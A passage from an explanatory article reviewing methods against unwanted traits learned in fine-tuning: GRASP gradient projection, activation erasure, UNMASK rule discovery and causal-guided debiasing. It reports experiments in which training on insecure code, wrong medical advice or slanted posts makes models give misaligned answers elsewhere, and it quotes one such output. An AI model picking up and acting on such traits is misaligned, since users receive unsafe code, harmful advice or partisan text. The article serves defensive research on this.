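1. The developer fine-tunes the model with LoRA as usual.
2. For each weight matrix, the developer computes the strongest pattern, uvᵀ, of the update and discards the rest.
3. The developer starts again from the pretrained model and repeats the training, removing that pattern from every gradient g before it changes the weights:

g ← g − ⟨g, uvᵀ⟩ uvᵀ

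The angle brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding the products, which gives the amount of the pattern in the gradient. The table works through this for a two-by-two matrix.

| | First row | Second row | Amount of the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update from ordinary fine-tuning | 3, 1 | 1, 3 | 4 |
| Its strongest pattern, uvᵀ | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1 |
| A gradient during retraining | 3, 1 | 2, 0 | 3 |
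| The same gradient after projection | 1.5, −0.5 | 0.5, −1.5 | 0 |
| Pretrained weights | 5, 1 | 2, 4 | 6 |

The gradient contains 3 units of the pattern, so GRASP subtracts 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 from each entry. The pretrained weights contain 6 units, which stays the same after any number of projected steps. GRASP stops fine-tuning from adding to the trait but doesn't remove what the model already had.

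Other methods erase the trait. Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, removes chosen directions from the model's internal activations during training, so the model can't use them even where they help. This can hurt performance on the task, as erasing word overlap can. A coding assistant, for example, may need some representation of malicious programmers to recognise an attack. When Nadaf erased a misalignment-related set of directions throughout training on harmful advice, misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, but the model's score on the narrow task it was being trained on also fell, from 0.902 to zero. That score partly measures harmfulness, so the two drops are not independent.

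By a second theorem, under the same assumptions, GRASP removes nearly all of the trait's push and at most a fraction of about 1/√r of the task's. In practice the pattern could return, because the AdamW optimiser rescales gradients after the projection and LoRA trains two small factors instead of ΔW itself. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues checked for this in one model with 196 LoRA matrices and found that the pattern's average share of the update fell from 0.72 to 0.015.

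### Insecure code, medical advice and financial posts

The researchers tested GRASP on two Qwen2.5 models, a 32-billion-parameter coding model and a 1.5-billion-parameter chat model. In the first two experiments, the task itself was harmful, either writing flawed code or giving subtly wrong medical advice. A method succeeds if the model learns this narrow behaviour without spreading it to other subjects. In the third experiment, they fine-tuned the chat model on 3,407 Reddit posts about finance, 70% of them right-leaning and the rest neutral, and then had it write about subjects such as immigration and gun control.

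| | Ordinary fine-tuning | Erasing during training | GRASP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code: misaligned answers elsewhere | 4.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Insecure code: task performance | 93.9% | 84.8% | 92.3% |
| Medical advice: misaligned answers elsewhere | 2.7% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Medical advice: fit to the training style (0 to 5) | 2.28 | 2.85 | 2.28 |
| Financial posts: political lean (0 left, 1 right) | 0.473 | 0.459 | 0.397 |
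| Financial posts: financial substance (0 to 5) | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.99 |

The insecure-code result is the strongest. GRASP produced no misaligned answers in 800 attempts, which is consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.4%. It kept most of the task performance, reaching 86.2% after two passes over the data, the number used for ordinary fine-tuning, and 92.3% after three. The researchers also tried projecting out a direction found from labelled examples of aligned and misaligned answers. Misalignment fell to 0.6% after one pass but was back at 3.3% after two, apparently because the model had learned another way to represent the trait. With GRASP, misalignment stayed at zero after both two and three passes.

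On medical advice, GRASP clearly improved on ordinary fine-tuning, but its advantage over erasing is uncertain. Their misalignment rates, 0.5% for GRASP and 1.3% for erasing, differ by only about six answers in 800, and erasing fit the training style better. Applying the erasure only when the finished model answers questions lowered misalignment to 0.3%, but the model then refused 65 of the 800 questions and scored only 1.18 for fit.

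The political experiment is harder to interpret. The model had a lean of 0.336 before fine-tuning, which shifted by 0.137 with ordinary fine-tuning and by 0.061 with GRASP. Asked about the proper role of government, the ordinary fine-tuned model wrote that "some legislators are trying to force all Americans into socialism", while the GRASP version discussed security and property without accusing anyone. But the model scored 1.69 for financial substance before fine-tuning, well above either fine-tuned version. Fine-tuning on Reddit posts made it worse at the task, and GRASP may have helped partly by making it learn less from them. A useful control would be to stop ordinary training once its update was as small as GRASP's and compare the two models.

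### When the trait is not the strongest direction

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues chose datasets that plausibly fit their assumptions, and none of their experiments deliberately violates one. They argue that if the trait is not dominant, the theorem guarantees nothing and the method correctly identifies nothing. They are right about the theorem, but the algorithm always blocks the strongest pattern, even if that pattern is what the model is meant to learn.

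They suggest checking for a gap between the first and second singular values before relying on the method. The first was on average 2.3 times the second for medical advice and 2.8 times for financial posts. But a simple task concentrated in one direction would produce the same kind of gap.

These gaps are also too small for the theory to explain the results. If the trait is a single pattern, the second singular value must come from the task and noise. The theorem can then guarantee a match of at most

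1 − 2σ₂/(σ₁ + σ₂),

which is about 0.39 for a ratio of 2.3. With a match of 0.39, the projection would remove only about 15% of the trait's push (0.39²). The real match was probably much better, since misalignment fell by four-fifths, but the evidence for that is the experiment itself. The surprise assumption fits poorly too. For medical advice, the first pattern accounted for 60% of the update's squared size, which makes it only 1.2 times as large as everything else combined.

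The strongest direction isn't always the unwanted one. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) found intended skills such as mathematics among the leading directions of weight updates. In one model, the direction that revealed an unusual behaviour ranked twelfth.

The result depends heavily on which directions are blocked. Nadaf also projected a set of directions out of the gradients, but took them from the activations of the untuned model. The rate of misaligned answers was 26.6%, against 26.7% without the projection. In another test, blocking directions taken from real weight updates, which is closer to GRASP, lowered the rate slightly, from 22.6% to 20.9%. It also made the model much worse than an ordinary fine-tuned version at portraying a harmful character on request. Blocking new reliance on a trait may therefore have some of the same drawbacks as erasing the trait, and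 Gilligan-Lee and colleagues did not run a test like this.

Steering a model too strongly away from a trait can strengthen it. Drake and Eberstadt steered models away from the misalignment direction during full fine-tuning on bad medical advice, and misaligned answers rose from about 19% to 28% in a 32-billion-parameter model and from 24% to 50% in a smaller one. Steering drives the model towards the opposite of the trait, whereas projection only stops movement along the direction, so this result doesn't refute GRASP. In the same paper, training at right angles to the direction reduced the misalignment caused by fine-tuning on insecure code.

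GRASP would be a poor fit for the film-review classifier from earlier sections. The task has only two answers, so the strongest pattern could easily be sentiment itself rather than a link between gender and sentiment. If the pretrained model already contained the stereotype, fine-tuning would add little to it, and GRASP would not remove what was already there. The method suits a dataset in which one unexpected tone or attitude appears throughout varied material, such as customer-service replies written by people who were rude to women.

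### Shortcuts written as code

Ravuru and Srivastava search the text instead of the weights, which gives each suspected shortcut a readable description. In the first stage of UNMASK, GPT-4o reads batches of training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns. It writes each pattern as short Python code that returns true or false for any text. For example, one rule for natural language inference checks whether the hypothesis is more than 1.5 times as long as the premise.

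The program runs every rule on 5,000 examples and keeps those that predict a label in each of two separate parts of the data. On MNLI this reduced 625 proposals to ten. The trained classifier may not use a rule even if it predicts the label in the data, so the next stage tests the classifier itself. GPT-4o rewrites examples to make the rule false while keeping the correct label. A second model, Qwen3-32B, labels each rewritten example without seeing the original label, and the program discards the rewrite if the two labels differ. If the classifier's probability for the label the rule predicts then falls by more than three percentage points, and the drop is statistically significant, Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that the classifier relies on the pattern.

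| Rule | Associated label | Change in BERT's probability (points) |
|---|---|---|
| More than two words in common | Entailment | −15.0 |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as the premise | Neutral | −11.1 |
| Negation word in the hypothesis | Contradiction | −7.9 |
| "Always" or "every" in the premise, "never" or "no" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | −7.4 (not confirmed) |

The test confirmed nine of the ten rules for BERT and six for RoBERTa. RoBERTa showed almost no reliance on three patterns that BERT used, which suggests that a strong correlation in the data need not affect the model. Ravuru and Srivastava draw this conclusion from the last row, because its rule had the strongest association with its label. That evidence is weaker, because only 27 rewritten examples were available for the rule and its effect was about as large as that of negation, which they did confirm.

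A rewrite can also change more than its target. In one example, GPT-4o removed "all" and "neither" from a pair of sentences about temples in Nepal, which made four rules false. The measured effect is therefore the effect of the whole edit. However, a person who checked 100 accepted rewrites agreed that 94 had kept the right label.

Ravuru and Srivastava then sort the training examples by confirmed rule and label, and use the groups to balance or reweight the data. With their best method, BERT's accuracy on HANS, the test of misleading word overlap, rose from 52.4% to 65.0%, and RoBERTa's rose from 74.5% to 78.6%. Much of the gain didn't require GPT-4o. With a slightly simpler training method, rules from plain word statistics brought BERT to 60.5%, compared with 63.8% for UNMASK. The UNMASK figure varied by about four points between runs.

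They also applied UNMASK to CivilComments, a set of online comments labelled for toxicity. They measured accuracy separately for toxic and harmless comments about each of eight identity groups and reported the worst result. BERT's worst result rose from 59.0% to 71.8%, about the same as the 70.1% that earlier researchers had reached with hand-labelled groups. The search used no identity labels but recovered six of the eight identities, all except "male" and "female".

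On SST-2, the ten strongest rules all concerned evaluative words such as "best" and "awful", and none involved gender. This is weak evidence, since the search kept only ten rules, but it suggests that any link between gender and sentiment in that dataset is modest. UNMASK can find only shortcuts that a simple rule can express, which excludes shortcuts such as a topic or a style. It would probably have missed the malicious persona in the insecure code.

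### Pairs of examples that expose a stereotype

An earlier method looks for biased examples in the model's internal representations. In *Causal-Guided Active Learning for Debiasing Large Language Models*, Du, Sun and colleagues (2024) search for pairs of questions that a model represents almost identically although their correct answers differ. They keep the pairs for which the model gives the same answer to both questions, getting one right and one wrong. They reason that whatever the two representations share must have led the model to that answer, and that it can't be the meaning, because questions with the same meaning wouldn't have different correct answers.

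In one example, a pharmacist and a farm worker are both looking for a house, and Llama 2 is asked whose family can buy one without government help. The text doesn't say, but the model chose the pharmacist's. In the matching question, the text said that the farm worker's family was using housing vouchers, and the model correctly named that family as the one receiving benefits. An algorithm groups question pairs whose shared representations are similar, and GPT-4 describes what each group has in common, which here it suggested was "occupational status".

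The method found seven of the nine kinds of social stereotype covered by BBQ, a bias test. GPT-4's training data presumably included discussion of these stereotypes, so this doesn't show that the method would recognise an unfamiliar one. But on other data it suggested some patterns that Du and colleagues believe were unreported, including speculative words such as "perhaps" in the hypothesis of an inference question.

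Du and colleagues then added the descriptions to the prompt and told the model to ignore those factors. Llama 2's accuracy on BBQ rose from 47.6% to 51.5%, compared with 51.1% for a prompt written by people who already knew the stereotypes. On a second stereotype test, accuracy rose from about 24% to 26.3% with the researchers' own wording, and to 60.3% when they borrowed the wording of the human-written prompt. The discovery step may still be useful for fine-tuning, because a developer could use the biased pairs to choose which examples to rewrite. However, this step needs access to the model's hidden states, which developers of closed models don't usually provide.

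### What people still have to judge

An automatic search can establish that a classifier relies on a feature, but not that the reliance is wrong. Of the ten "spurious" features that UNMASK found for toxicity, insults such as "idiot" and "stupid" had the largest effect. Removing them lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by 67 percentage points. Insults often make a comment toxic, so a developer shouldn't train the classifier to ignore them. The more useful finding is that the classifier misses hostility expressed in other words, and the remedy is to add examples of it.

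The political experiment also required a choice about what to count as bias. On the scale Gilligan-Lee and colleagues used, 0.5 is neutral. The untreated model scored 0.336, left of neutral, and fine-tuning on right-leaning posts moved the score to 0.473, closer to neutral. The researchers counted this as harmful drift because they took the untreated model as the standard. Measured against 0.5, fine-tuning reduced the bias and GRASP restored some of it.

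GRASP can block a trait that nobody has named, but the researchers had to name the trait to measure whether GRASP had worked. They knew to ask about ethics and politics because they had chosen datasets with those traits. A developer with an unfamiliar dataset could give the ordinary and GRASP versions the same wide range of prompts, then ask people who don't know which version is which to describe any consistent differences. If the main difference was a skill the developer wanted, the developer should keep the ordinary version.
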